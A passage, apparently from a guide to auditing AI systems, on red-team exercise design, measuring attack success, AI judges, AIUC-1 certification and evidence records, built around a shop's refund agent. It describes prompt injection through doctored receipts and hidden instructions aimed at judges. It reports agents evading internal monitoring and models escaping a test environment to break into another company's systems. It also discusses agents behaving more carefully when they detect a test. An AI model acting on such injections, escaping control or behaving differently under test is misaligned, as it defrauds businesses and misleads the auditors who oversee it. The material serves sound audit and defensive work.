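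### When the auditor uses AI

AI tools let auditors examine whole populations instead of samples. At the shop, a model could read the conversations behind all 2,400 large refunds and flag the refunds the shop probably didn't owe, a task that would take a person weeks.

The reviewing model may make the same mistakes as the agent. A hidden instruction that works on the agent may well work on a reviewer from the same model family. Suppose the agent and the reviewer each miss 10% of 1,000 fraudulent requests. If their mistakes are independent, about 10 requests get past both. That number rises to about 50 if the mistakes have a correlation of 0.44, and to 100 if they coincide completely.

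Ghanem and Al-Bander derive the 0.44 from an earlier experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges would. They use the design effect formula, which also applies to similar attack prompts. The judges were rating texts, not auditing, so the figure may not carry over, but it suggests that buying from another vendor solves only part of the problem.

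The auditor should use ordinary code for any check it can handle, such as comparing release and payment times. For the other checks, the auditor can plant refunds already known to be proper or wrongful, then measure how many wrongful ones the reviewer misses and how many proper ones it flags.

Large audit firms have been slow to take such measurements. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that the FRC reviewed the automated tools of the six largest UK firms in 2025 and found that none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. Only one firm had any indicators for it. The firms therefore had little basis for claiming that the tools improved audits, though this doesn't mean that the tools made audits worse. In the US, the PCAOB has stressed that people must continue to supervise the output of generative AI.

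### Access to sensitive evidence

Some of the best evidence is too dangerous or too private to hand over. Gomez and colleagues describe three arrangements for frontier developers.

With tiered access, each auditor sees only what their task requires. Generalists read policies, governance documents and personnel and finance records, while technical specialists can examine model weights, red-team logs and security incidents. The specialists work in a clean room, a closed environment without an outside network connection, where they can't copy text, attach a drive or capture the screen. They have to go to the developer's headquarters to see the most sensitive material. Another arrangement limits how long auditors have access and how many queries they can make. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, had rate-limited access of this kind to the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models.

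Each arrangement affects what the auditor can prove. With a limit of 50 queries a day, a test of 299 cases would take six days. If nothing may leave the clean room, the audit file can't contain the evidence. The auditor could instead file a hash and a description of the evidence, if the developer agrees to keep the original for later reviewers.

It might be enough for the auditor to read customers' conversations on the shop's premises and take away only order numbers, amounts and times.

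### Assessors inside the developer

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices, with access like that of an employee who does similar risk assessments. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published the proposal on 21 September 2026. The evaluators would test live systems, question staff and read internal documents, so they could compare the developer's claims with what they see.

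Two early cases show the value and limits of this:

- In March 2026, METR, an independent evaluation organisation, had one person at Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The evaluator found several unknown vulnerabilities, including a way for agents' activity to escape monitoring that would have been very hard to spot from outside.
- In July and August, METR and the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned. They investigated how internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

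Charnock and colleagues want a continuous presence, because a developer's systems can change soon after a short visit. Anthropic's chief executive has committed to ongoing access, and OpenAI's has promised employee-like access.

The proposal creates security risks because evaluators may overhear conversations or see systems outside their remit, and what they learn could help a competitor. Developers can reduce these risks with escorts, company laptops, checks on any notes taken out of the building, and waiting periods before an evaluator may join a rival. But a developer that controls the evaluators' laptops and notes also has some control over their evidence. Staff may also censor themselves, or move sensitive discussions to channels that the evaluators can't see.

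Long stays threaten independence more directly, because evaluators may soften their findings about people they see every day or hope to work for. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating the evaluators or having colleagues outside the developer review their findings. With rotation, each new evaluator has to learn the systems. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, letting the developer redact only narrowly defined sensitive information.

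The proposal draws on nuclear power and banking, where inspectors already work on site and represent a public authority that the company can't send away. Invited evaluators have a weaker position, and if the developer pays them, they reach at most grade 2 on the first of Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales. Permanent evaluators may also advise on a repair and later test it, which would create the same self-review threat that the shop's consultant faces. For an audit opinion, it would be safer to have someone else test the repairs.

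## Evidence from red-team exercises

In a red-team exercise, people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a system do something forbidden. METR, for example, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. Skilled attackers can find faults that are missing from the risk and control matrix. To use the result as evidence, the auditor has to know who attacked which version, for how long, and what counted as success.

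### Terms to agree before the first attack

An exercise against the refund agent could have these terms:

| Term | At the shop | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A customer who wants money the shop doesn't owe and has no help from inside | A dishonest employee would attack different controls |
| Skill | Three testers, one of whom attacks language models for a living | Beginners may miss what a professional finds in an hour |
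| Access | Customer chat, image uploads and ten test accounts, but no view of the prompt or filter | Anyone who can read the filter's rules can write around them |
| Time | Five days per tester, 120 hours in all | Most systems look safe for the first ten minutes |
| Version and safeguards | Agent and filter as of 14 September, with every control on and a simulated bank behind the payment system | With the filter off, the result is about a different system |
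| Success | The agent requests a refund that the policy excludes | Without a fixed definition, people can argue a bad result away |
| Records | Every conversation in full, with images and tool calls | Successes alone don't give a rate |
| Retest | New attacks after each repair | A repair may stop only the attack that prompted it |

Defining success takes the most thought. Suppose a tester talks the agent into requesting $400, but the hold stops the payment. The auditor should record both that the agent made the request and that the shop lost no money, because the first result concerns the model and its filter and the second concerns the controls as a whole. The definition also has to state what counts as an attempt. If a tester succeeds after 30 messages, the success rate is one in one when each conversation is an attempt, but one in 30 when each message is.

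The auditor needs a record of the failed attacks, which testers may be tempted to leave out, to calculate the attack success rate and to see what the testers tried. If they spent 100 of the 120 hours rephrasing one story about a broken lamp, they hardly tested hidden instructions.

In the retest, the testers should replay the original attack and also try new variants, because engineers might have blocked only the exact sentence on the doctored receipt. A receipt with a different sentence would then still get through. The testers should also spend some time attacking the repair itself, and send a batch of ordinary messages to check whether honest customers can still get refunds.

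Often the company has already run its own red-team exercise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two kinds of assessment that an outside assessor can then do. In a confirmatory assessment, the assessor examines how the developer ran its tests and whether they support its conclusions, for example by repeating some of them. In a robustness assessment, the assessor applies independent methods. Repeating tests takes little work if the transcripts are complete, but it can't reveal an attack that the developer's team never thought of.

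### What a success or a failure proves

A single successful attack proves that the tested version has a weakness. If the shop claims that the agent never requests an excluded refund, one such request disproves the claim, and the auditor doesn't need to measure how often attacks succeed. The auditor only needs to rule out mistakes in the exercise, such as an order that actually qualified for a refund.

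A campaign in which the testers fail proves much less than one in which they succeed. The auditor can report that three people with a customer's access found no way to obtain an excluded refund from the September version in 120 hours, but not that the agent resists manipulation, because a fourth tester might succeed. The auditor also can't apply the confidence limits for a sample with no exceptions, because the testers' ideas aren't a random sample of all possible attacks.

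When testers find no flaws in an agent, the auditor can learn more from that result by checking how good the testers are. Engineers could build a copy of the agent with five known flaws, such as a filter that skips images, and let the testers attack it without telling them what to look for. Their failure to find flaws in the real agent is meaningful evidence that it is secure if they find four of the five known flaws, but very weak evidence if they find only one.

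When testers find weaknesses, a second team can help estimate how many are left. Suppose one team finds eight and another, working separately, finds six, including four that the first team also found. The second team found half of the weaknesses that the first team found. If it also found half of all weaknesses, there are 12 in total, and the teams have found ten of them. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

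### Why success rates are hard to compare

Customers choosing between two agents would like to compare attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack works better, because the rates either measure different things or poorly measure what they are supposed to capture.

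The number of attempts alone can greatly change the reported success rate. Suppose each attack on the refund agent has a 2% chance of success. One evaluator counts single attempts and reports 2%. Another gives each attacker 50 attempts and counts the attackers who succeed at least once. If the attempts are independent, the second evaluator should expect a rate of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, for the same agent.

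Attackers also differ. A program that sends a published list of attacks doesn't change its plan when the agent refuses, as a person would. Engineers can also read the list and train the filter on it. Training on known attacks can distort even comparisons within one organization. If the engineers used July's successful attacks to improve September's filter, the September version will do well on those attacks. Replaying them shows whether the repairs worked, but testers should also spend equal time on new attacks against each version, without knowing which is which, to find out which is harder to beat.

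The measured success rate of a red-team attack depends partly on how success is scored. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers on red-teaming and finds that researchers often take their success criterion from an earlier dataset, classifier or judge prompt without stating it. The paper also applies eight ways of scoring harmfulness to identical model outputs. The choice of scoring method and cutoff changed the attack success rate and, in one comparison, changed which model looked more robust. The experiment used only two models, two attacks and prompts from a single English dataset, so it can't show how often the ranking changes. Still, the one reversal is reason to doubt a ranking published without its scoring rule.

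The choice of cutoff can change the measured success rate as much as an improvement in the model can. Suppose a judge rates 200 replies for harm from 1 to 5, giving 12 a 5 and 18 a 4. The success rate is 6% if only a 5 counts as a success, and 15% if a 4 counts too.

### Checking an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that reads a transcript and decides whether the attack succeeded. The shop doesn't need one to spot refunds for excluded orders, because ordinary code can check the agent's requests against a list of those orders. But the agent might also promise a customer money in a message, and a person or an AI judge would have to read thousands of conversations to catch that.

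A judge can mark a successful attack as resisted (a false pass), which lowers the reported attack success rate, or mark a resisted attack as successful (a false fail), which raises it.

Suppose the auditor runs 2,000 attacks that try to extract a promise from the agent, and the shop and the auditor have agreed that at most 5% may succeed. The judge flags 100 successes, so the agent barely passes. Two people then read all 100 flagged conversations and a random 380 of the 1,900 others. They work separately from a written definition of a promise, without seeing the judge's verdicts. A third person settles their disagreements.

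They find that 80 of the 100 flagged conversations contain a promise. They also find eight promises among the 380 that the judge had cleared. That is 2.1%, which suggests about 40 among all 1,900:

| | Attack succeeded | Agent resisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reports success | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Judge reports resistance | about 40 | about 1,860 | 1,900 |
| Total | about 120 | about 1,880 | 2,000 |

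The corrected rate is 120 in 2,000, or 6%, and the agent fails. The estimate of 40 false passes is uncertain. At 95% confidence there could be about 70, which would put the rate at 7.5%.

The judge finds only 80 of 120 successful attacks, or two thirds. This figure is more useful than the judge's overall rate of agreement with people, which its supplier could truthfully advertise as 97% (about 1,940 of 2,000 verdicts), because a judge that cleared every conversation would still be right 94% of the time.

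If human reviewers read a random 100 of the 2,000 conversations, they would see only about six successful attacks, too few to measure how many the judge misses. It's better for them to read every conversation the judge flagged and a large sample of the rest.

Once the auditor knows the error rates, a formula corrects later results:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, 0.667, and f is the share of resisted attacks that it wrongly flags, 20 in 1,880 or 0.0106. Suppose the engineers repair the agent and the judge then flags 40 of 2,000 new attacks, or 2%. The formula gives a true rate of about 1.4%. Roughly 21 of the 40 flags would be false fails, so engineers who treated every flag as a fault would spend about half their time on attacks the agent had resisted.

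The formula holds only while the judge's error rates stay the same. After the repair, the agent may word its promises more vaguely, and the judge may miss more of them. People should therefore label a new sample after every substantial change to the agent or the judge. They should also label a sample from each agent when comparing two, because a judge that detects blunt promises better than roundabout ones will score the roundabout agent too favourably.

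Hidden instructions can also mislead a judge, so the auditor should plant a few successful attacks containing hidden instructions to return a harmless verdict, and check whether the judge marks them as harmless.

### AIUC-1 and its evidence

The AIUC-1 standard requires adversarial testing for an AI agent to be certified. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025. Its controls cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, while Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reports more than 50. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so any total soon goes out of date.

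*AIUC-1*, a page on the anonymous wiki ai-era.pages.dev, lists four kinds of evidence: legal, technical, operational and third-party. For the shop, these might be the refund policy, the agent's tool settings, the weekly review notes and the results of outside attack tests.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, in July 2026, happens to use an unauthorised refund as its example. The codes in the table are AIUC-1's own:

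| Code | Evidence | What it could be at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| D003.1 | Settings that authorise and validate tools | The agent can call only the order lookup and the refund request |
| D003.2 | Rate or transaction limits | A limit per refund or per customer |
| D003.3 | Records of tool calls | The agent's log |
| D003.4 | Human approval, as an optional extra | The hold above $100 |
| D004.1 | A test that attempts unauthorised actions | The red team's attacks |

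D004.1 comes closest to a red-team exercise. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside experts must test at least every three months whether the agent's tools can take unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions beyond their scope. Fieldguide (2026), whose AI platform for auditors holds the certificate, describes thousands of adversarial scenarios derived from real incidents.

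That is far more testing than an ordinary SOC 2 examination includes. But the number of scenarios doesn't show how hard the test was, since thousands of variants may come from a few templates. A buyer should ask how many templates there were, how many attacks may succeed before an agent fails, and who or what judged the replies.

The table also doesn't guarantee that a certified shop has closed its gaps. Under AIUC's wording of the example, a shop could satisfy D003.2 by limiting each refund without setting any limit per customer, and the trick with three small refunds would still work.

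Quarterly tests can also leave some versions of a system untested. If the shop's engineers change the prompt every two weeks, customers use six or seven versions in a quarter, and the testers may attack only one. AIUC recommends a targeted reassessment after material changes, such as a new model version, prompt, tool or approval threshold. An auditor can use the change log to check whether these reassessments took place.

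### Who tests, who audits and who insures

An outside auditor assesses the controls. Sensiba, an accounting firm accredited for this work, says the assessment covers production code, configuration and logs. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the auditor's material and issues the certificate.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that takes most organisations four to eight weeks. AIUC's team looks for gaps, helps the customer close them, and then tests the agent. The auditor then decides whether the agent conforms. Schellman stresses that, as the auditor, it only assesses and gives no advice. That protects the auditor's independence, but AIUC tests safeguards it helped put in place, so it has the same self-review problem as the shop's consultant.

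Independent accreditation bodies oversee the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, and the AICPA governs SOC 2, but Zeltser points out that AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard. The customer picks one of these auditors and also decides which agent to certify, since the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The chief executive of Schellman, which sells these audits and was the first firm authorised to do them, welcomed the pairing of AIUC-1 with SOC 2.

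Some people argue that AIUC has a reason to test hard because, as an insurer, it pays when a certified agent causes a loss. *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, calls this "skin in the game". Others object that AIUC earns money at every stage, since it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis partly because the companies they rated were paying them.

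Which incentive is stronger depends on the amounts. Suppose AIUC earned $50,000 a year from certifying and insuring a weak agent that had a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. The expected loss would be $20,000, so AIUC would still expect to make money. If other insurers bore 90% of the claim, AIUC's expected loss would be only $2,000. If the agent had a 10% chance of causing the claim and AIUC bore all of it, the expected loss would be $100,000, and AIUC would be better off refusing the certificate. Insurance therefore discourages AIUC from certifying very bad agents, but not necessarily mediocre ones.

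The incentive also applies only to losses that somebody insures and claims. If a certified customer buys no policy and its agent fails, AIUC loses no money, though its reputation may suffer. The same is true if a shopper's address leaks and the shopper never finds out. AIUC could strengthen the favourable reading by publishing how many agents fail its tests and how often certified agents lead to claims.

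AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance. It also warned that relying on a few providers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence", and wrote that a certificate shouldn't replace an institution's own judgement.

Zeltser advises buyers to treat the report as useful evidence that someone tested agent-specific controls, and then to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows it covered. He would also ask for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Documents alone can satisfy the standard for some of the safety and society controls, so buyers who care about them should find out whether anyone tested them.

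### The pairing with SOC 2

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a partnership with AIUC. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call the resulting certification the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, reports that it is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

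A Type 2 examination and AIUC-1 testing could complement each other. An accountant could test whether the shop's hold worked from July to September, which an attack on a single day can't establish. The accountant might never check whether a customer can talk the agent into small refunds, but an AIUC-1 tester could.

The results can support one claim only if they concern the same system at the same time. If the Type 2 report covers July to September and the testers attack a new version in October, neither result shows how well the earlier version resisted attack. A reader of the combined report should therefore first compare the dates and versions in both parts. The word "independent" also needs some care as long as AIUC tests agents it may insure.

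### When the agent behaves differently under test

A red-team result is only useful if the agent behaves with customers as it did with the testers. Language models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then act more carefully. The auditor can search the agent's reasoning for remarks about tests, but finding none is weak evidence that the agent didn't detect the test. As AIUC notes, the Financial Stability Board's 2026 consultation report warns that the reasoning a model displays may not reflect the steps it took.

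Mundane details can also reveal that the environment is a test. For example, all ten test accounts may have been created on the same morning and have one order each. To check how easy the test attacks are to spot, the auditor can mix 100 of them with 100 of the 304 real attempts that the filter blocked in the quarter, remove the labels, and ask a reader to sort them into test and real. A reader who gets about half right is guessing. If the reader gets 180 of the 200 right, the agent might be able to tell the difference too.

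Replaying live conversations is a more direct check. The auditor takes 200 conversations in which a customer asked for an excluded refund and sends the customers' opening messages to the same version of the agent in the test environment. Only the agent's replies to these opening messages can be compared, because a customer's later messages may not fit the agent's new reply.

Suppose the agent's first reply was a refusal in 150 of the live cases and 180 of the replays, with 35 approvals turning into refusals and five refusals turning into approvals. Chance alone should change about as many answers in each direction, so it is a very poor explanation for this difference. The agent is stricter under test, whether because it recognised the test or because something about the test accounts looked suspicious. The red team's success rate is therefore probably lower than it would be in live use.

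With the shop's consent, the testers can also attack the live agent from ordinary accounts, using real cards to place real orders for lamps. Only the attack itself could then reveal the test to the agent. Someone senior has to know about the exercise and cap the amounts of money involved, and the testers must stay away from other customers' data. These attacks cost more than simulated ones, so the testers would have to limit themselves to a few, chosen from those that came closest to working in the test environment.

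None of these checks would reliably catch an agent that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, since those circumstances may not arise in 200 live conversations. For that risk, the auditor should put more weight on controls outside the model, such as the $100 hold.

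## Recording each result as pass or fail

By mid-October 2026, the shop's auditor has compared release times, sent attacks through the filter and read the notes from 13 weekly reviews. The auditor now enters each result in an evidence record, a form with fixed fields. A colleague can't check a "pass" by itself, but can use the other fields to repeat the test or at least redo the arithmetic.

### One record for the refund agent

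For the hold on large refunds, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | R-02: a customer talks the agent into a refund that the shop doesn't owe |
| Control | C-02: the payment system holds every refund above $100 until an authorised employee releases it |
| Test | T-02: compare release and payment times and check the employee's authority; a missing release record is a deviation |
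| System version | Payment rules 8.1, limit of $100 all quarter; agent versions 41 to 47 |
| Period covered | 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
| Date of test | 12 October 2026 |
| Population | 2,400 refunds above $100 in the payment ledger, matched to bank statements from every payment provider |
| Sample | 60 refunds drawn at random; the list and the generator's starting number are in the file |
| Measured value | No deviations in 60; upper limit 4.9% at 95% confidence |
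| Threshold and source | Tolerable rate of 5%, from the board's loss limit; agreed on 5 October 2026 |
| Result | Pass |
| Raw evidence | Payment log, release records, list of authorised employees, history of the limit, each with its hash |
| Tester and reviewer | J. Weiss; P. Hall, 15 October 2026 |

The period and the test date need separate fields because settings may have changed between them. The measured value is separate from the pass or fail result so that readers can apply their own limits. For example, a bank that tolerates only 3% can tell from the record that 60 clean refunds aren't enough. Putting the date next to the threshold makes it harder for anyone to change the threshold after seeing the result. The reviewer should also check the raw evidence for a few of the 60 refunds, because a completed form can still be wrong.

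People and programs also make errors when they copy figures into reports. Venturalitica's *60-Second Quickstart*, an introduction to a Spanish company's open-source compliance tool, shows an age ratio of 0.286 from a test run. Further down the page, a sample of the compliance document the tool drafts gives the age disparity as 0.36. A reader with a link to the original output can check which figure is right.

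### Results that are neither pass nor fail

A form that allows only "pass" and "fail" forces the auditor to misreport some controls. At least three more states are necessary:

- **Not tested.** The auditor left out the swear-word filter because it addresses no listed risk.
- **Not applicable.** A catalogue entry covers voice calls, but the agent only answers in writing. The record should give the reason and the name of whoever accepted it, because this is an easy way to get rid of an awkward control.
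- **Could not be tested.** One of the four filter servers lost its log for August, so nobody can establish which version of the filter ran on it. The loss may itself be a failure of another control.

A control that is untested, doesn't apply or can't be tested doesn't count as a pass. Suppose a company checks itself against 50 controls, of which 30 pass, two fail, eight go untested, six don't apply and four can't be tested. Only 30 of the 44 controls that apply have passed, or 68%, and 12 of the 44 have no result. Yet the company could announce that 48 of 50 controls, or 96%, showed no failure.

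Software can produce the same error without anyone intending to mislead. According to Venturalitica's *Policy Authoring Guide*, controls whose inputs are missing "will be silently skipped". If a policy has five controls and two of them need the model's predictions, a user who forgets to supply the predictions gets three results and no warning. Venturalitica's *API Reference* describes a strict mode that stops with an error instead. It turns on automatically when the check runs in an automated build system, but otherwise the user has to turn it on. An auditor should therefore check that every control has a result before looking at the results themselves.

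An exception is a failure that the company decides to accept temporarily. Suppose the filter blocked only 150 of 200 attacks, and the repaired version won't be ready until late November. The result stays "fail", but the shop adds an exception with an owner, a reason, a temporary safeguard and an end date. The safeguard is that an employee reads every refund request that comes with an image until 30 November. The owner should be someone accountable for the losses, such as the head of payments, rather than the engineer making the repair. The exception needs an end date because it would probably become permanent without one. On 1 December, it lapses automatically and the filter is an open failure again.

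### Requirements written as executable checks

Once the fields have a fixed format, a program can fill in many of them. If an employee must release a large refund before payment, the shop can check this with a line of code that compares two times, and run it on every refund every night. Venturalitica's introduction turns law into code in the same way. It expresses the risk of discrimination as a rule that a certain ratio must exceed 0.8, then writes that rule as a statement that stops the program if the ratio is lower.

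Several groups published systems of this kind in 2026. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) mentions one that turns obligations under the EU's AI Act into 43 machine-checkable criteria. But each system has its own format, so an auditor whose clients use three systems has to learn three formats.

Computer security has a common format, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which NIST developed. An OSCAL file is structured text that both people and programs can read. FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government approves cloud services, requires it. The format consists of separate models, each for one kind of document:

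| Model | What it holds | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Catalog | A library of controls | The Cloud Security Alliance's list of AI controls |
| Profile | A selection of controls for one situation | The controls that apply to the refund agent |
| Component definition | How a product or tool implements certain controls | The payment system supplier's description of its hold function |
| System security plan | How the whole system implements the selected controls | The $100 limit, where it applies and who maintains it |
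| Assessment plan | What to test, when and against which criteria | The written test of the hold |
| Assessment results | Outcomes, measured values and times | The record for the hold |
| Plan of action and milestones | Repairs for failed controls | The new filter, due in November |

The documents refer to one another by identifier, so a program can find every failed test that has no repair plan, but it can't find a control that somebody left out of the profile because it would have failed its test.

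### Sixteen additions for AI

In April 2026, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, proposed extending OSCAL to AI. They add 16 properties that a company can attach to a control:

| Question | Properties |
|---|---|
| What does the check measure, and how? | Metric, comparison operator, threshold, evaluation method (automated, manual or hybrid), target (system, dataset or model) |
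| When does it run, and what happens on failure? | Lifecycle phase, evaluation window, severity, enforcement mode (log, warn or block) |
| Why does it exist? | Identifiers of the risk, the treatment, the objective and the policy |
| Why is this limit acceptable? | Justification of the threshold, criteria for accepting the remaining risk, record of consultation with stakeholders |

A program reads the control, looks up the function for the metric, runs it on the data and compares the result with the threshold. It then writes an observation with the measured value and a finding that the control is either satisfied or not satisfied. If the control is not satisfied, the program also creates a risk entry and an item in the repair plan. A finding can have only these two states, so the company has to agree on another place to record a control that nobody could test.

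The four identifiers let a reader trace a failure back to its origin. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues give the example of a lender whose test for gender bias yields 0.65, below the threshold of 0.80. The failed control links to the treatment (reweighting the training data by group), then to the risk (gender discrimination in credit approval), the objective (non-discriminatory decisions) and the policy (a US guideline called the Four-Fifths Rule). In an ordinary audit file, someone would have to assemble this chain from a risk register, a policy document and a spreadsheet.

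The identifiers show only that someone linked the items, not that the metric measures the risk it is linked to. The paper's main example shows how much can go wrong with such a link.

### The credit-scoring run

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tried their format on a simple model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. They used a well-known public dataset of 1,000 loans in Germany, 700 good and 300 bad. Three controls examined the data before training, and two examined the trained model:

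| Control | Measured value | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance between good and bad loans | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Gender ratio | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Age ratio | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
| Accuracy of the model | 0.795 | At least 0.70 | Pass |
| Gender gap in the model's approvals | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

The gender and age ratios are disparate impact ratios, which are the rate of good outcomes in one group divided by the rate in another. The tool opened a repair item for the age failure, but the paper gives no owner or deadline for it. In blocking mode, the failure would have stopped training. The researchers continued, reweighted the data to reduce the gender gap, and left age for a later round.

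Just below these results, the paper reports a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, a ratio of 0.787. The gender control fails by this figure because it is under 0.80. Neither the paper nor the tool's guides explain why the table has 0.818.

The dataset does allow an explanation. Penn State's *Analysis of German Credit Data*, a set of course notes, breaks the loans down by a variable that combines sex and marital status. Its percentages yield whole numbers of borrowers only if the headings for good and bad loans are swapped. The labels come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), the version that the researchers used:

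| Code | Label | Good loans | Bad loans | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men, divorced or separated | 30 | 20 | 60.0% |
| 2 | Women, divorced, separated or married | 201 | 109 | 64.8% |
| 3 | Men, single | 402 | 146 | 73.4% |
| 4 | Men, married or widowed | 67 | 25 | 72.8% |

Dividing the lowest share of good loans by the highest gives 0.600 / 0.734 = 0.818, the figure in the results. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a textbook page, lists this ratio as one way to summarise a comparison of several groups. But here both groups are men, so the "gender" ratio very probably compares divorced men with single men.

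The printed group rates come from a different calculation. Of the 310 borrowers with code 2, 109 (35.16%) had bad loans. Of the other 690, 191 (27.68%) did. The "positive rate" is therefore the share of bad loans, and 0.787 is the men's rate divided by the women's. Dividing the women's share of good loans by the men's would have given 64.8% / 72.3% = 0.897, a comfortable pass.

All three ratios use a label for sex that is wrong. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected edition of the same data, states that "sex cannot be recovered from the variable", because single men share code 2 with women who are or have been married. The gender control should therefore have been recorded as untestable, not as a pass or fail.

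A tool can make this mistake without anyone deciding to. Venturalitica's *Column Binding* explains that the software has a built-in list of synonyms and treats the dataset's ninth column as gender even if the user never says so. A record for such a test therefore needs more fields than the refund hold's record: the column that stands for each concept, the formula, and the number of people and good outcomes in each group. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues say that auditors need group figures, not just a flag. They printed theirs, so readers can notice the conflict, and anyone can recalculate the result because the data are public. A real bank's loan file wouldn't be public, and an outsider couldn't audit the flag without the flag's inputs.

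The age result has similar problems. Venturalitica's *Level 1*, a tutorial with the same three data checks, describes the test as using "raw age" and gives no age bands or group sizes. If each year of age forms its own group, a few borrowers can decide the result. The figure of 0.286 equals two sevenths, which would result if two of seven borrowers repaid at one age and everyone repaid at another. With Penn State's five age bands, the share of good loans ranges from 57.9% among borrowers up to 25 to 75.0% among those aged 60 to 64. That ratio is 0.77, which passes at the threshold of 0.50.

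It would fail at the gender threshold of 0.80. The researchers take that threshold from the Four-Fifths Rule, a hiring guideline that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of discrimination. They don't explain why the age threshold is 0.50, although one of their 16 properties is meant for recording such a justification. Venturalitica's tutorial warns engineers not to lower the limit to 0.3 just to get a pass. That is good advice, but one could also ask whether 0.50 was chosen to get a pass.

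Even the balance check doesn't match its description. The description sets a minimum of 20% bad loans in the dataset, but the tool divides bad loans by good ones, so 300 bad loans and 700 good ones give 0.429 instead of 0.3. A dataset with 170 bad loans in 1,000 would pass with a ratio of 0.205, although only 17% of its loans are bad.

OSCAL can hold all the missing fields, and the first author, who founded the company behind the tool, has made the tool's code public. But a file that satisfies every rule of the format can still contain a faulty test. This one passed when the researchers validated it against NIST's official schema, even though its gender test doesn't measure gender.

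### How long a result stays valid

The record for the refund hold will always be evidence about July to September. The shop may also want to use it in November, to avoid repeating every test whenever something changes. Whether it can depends on what changed:

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results still usable |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the agent's model, or an edited prompt | Test conversations, red-team attacks, outcome tests on the complete agent | Hold, order lookup, filter on its own |
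| New refund policy | Outcome tests, because the shop now owes different refunds | Order lookup, filter |
| New tool for issuing gift cards | Hold and red-team attacks, because money can leave by another route | Order lookup |
| New software that reads text in images for the filter | Filter and red-team attacks | Hold, order lookup |

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla turn this kind of reasoning into rules that a program can check. In their scheme, a company may reuse a record for a new release only if six conditions hold:

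1. Someone whom the company authorised for this control signed the record, and nobody has altered it since.
2. The control's own rules are the same, including its inputs, its maximum age and who may sign.
3. The system has the same intended use, setting and risk level.
4. Every input that the control depends on has the same hash as when the test ran.
5. The record is not older than its maximum age.
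6. The result was a pass.

The age limit matters even when nothing at the company has changed, because attackers learn and a vendor may alter a model without notice. AIUC-1's quarterly tests of attacks on agents set such a limit. The hash in the fourth condition is less reliable for language models, because identical inputs can lead to different outputs. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that reuse leads to the same decision as a full retest, but they therefore have to assume either that a control always gives the same decision for the same input or that both approaches apply the same statistical rule.

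A program called a release gate then checks that every mandatory control has a valid record. It doesn't rely on the separate program that decides which tests to rerun, so a mistake in that program can't let a release through. The researchers tested the gate against nine manipulations and faults, such as editing a failed result to a pass, signing one's own team's result, and presenting evidence from another deployment. Their gate stopped eight. A gate that checked only for signed passes under the current policy stopped three, and one that released the system whenever all scheduled tests had passed stopped one. This last gate also missed a mandatory test that had never run.

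In the case that got past all three gates, someone had changed the definition of the groups in a fairness test, but nobody had listed that definition among the test's inputs. The shop could easily make the same mistake. If the filter's record lists the filter model but not the separate software that reads text in images, an update to that software may cause the filter to miss faint writing on a receipt, even though all the listed hashes still match.

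### How often the list of inputs is incomplete

To find out how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 714 public machine learning projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool that reruns a step only if one of its declared inputs has changed. They replayed 38,083 saved changes, or commits, treating the output of each step as if it were audit evidence. After each commit, they compared what DVC would rerun with what the code showed it should rerun:

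| Rule for rerunning steps | Steps rerun | Commits with a stale result | Same, counting changes to installed software |
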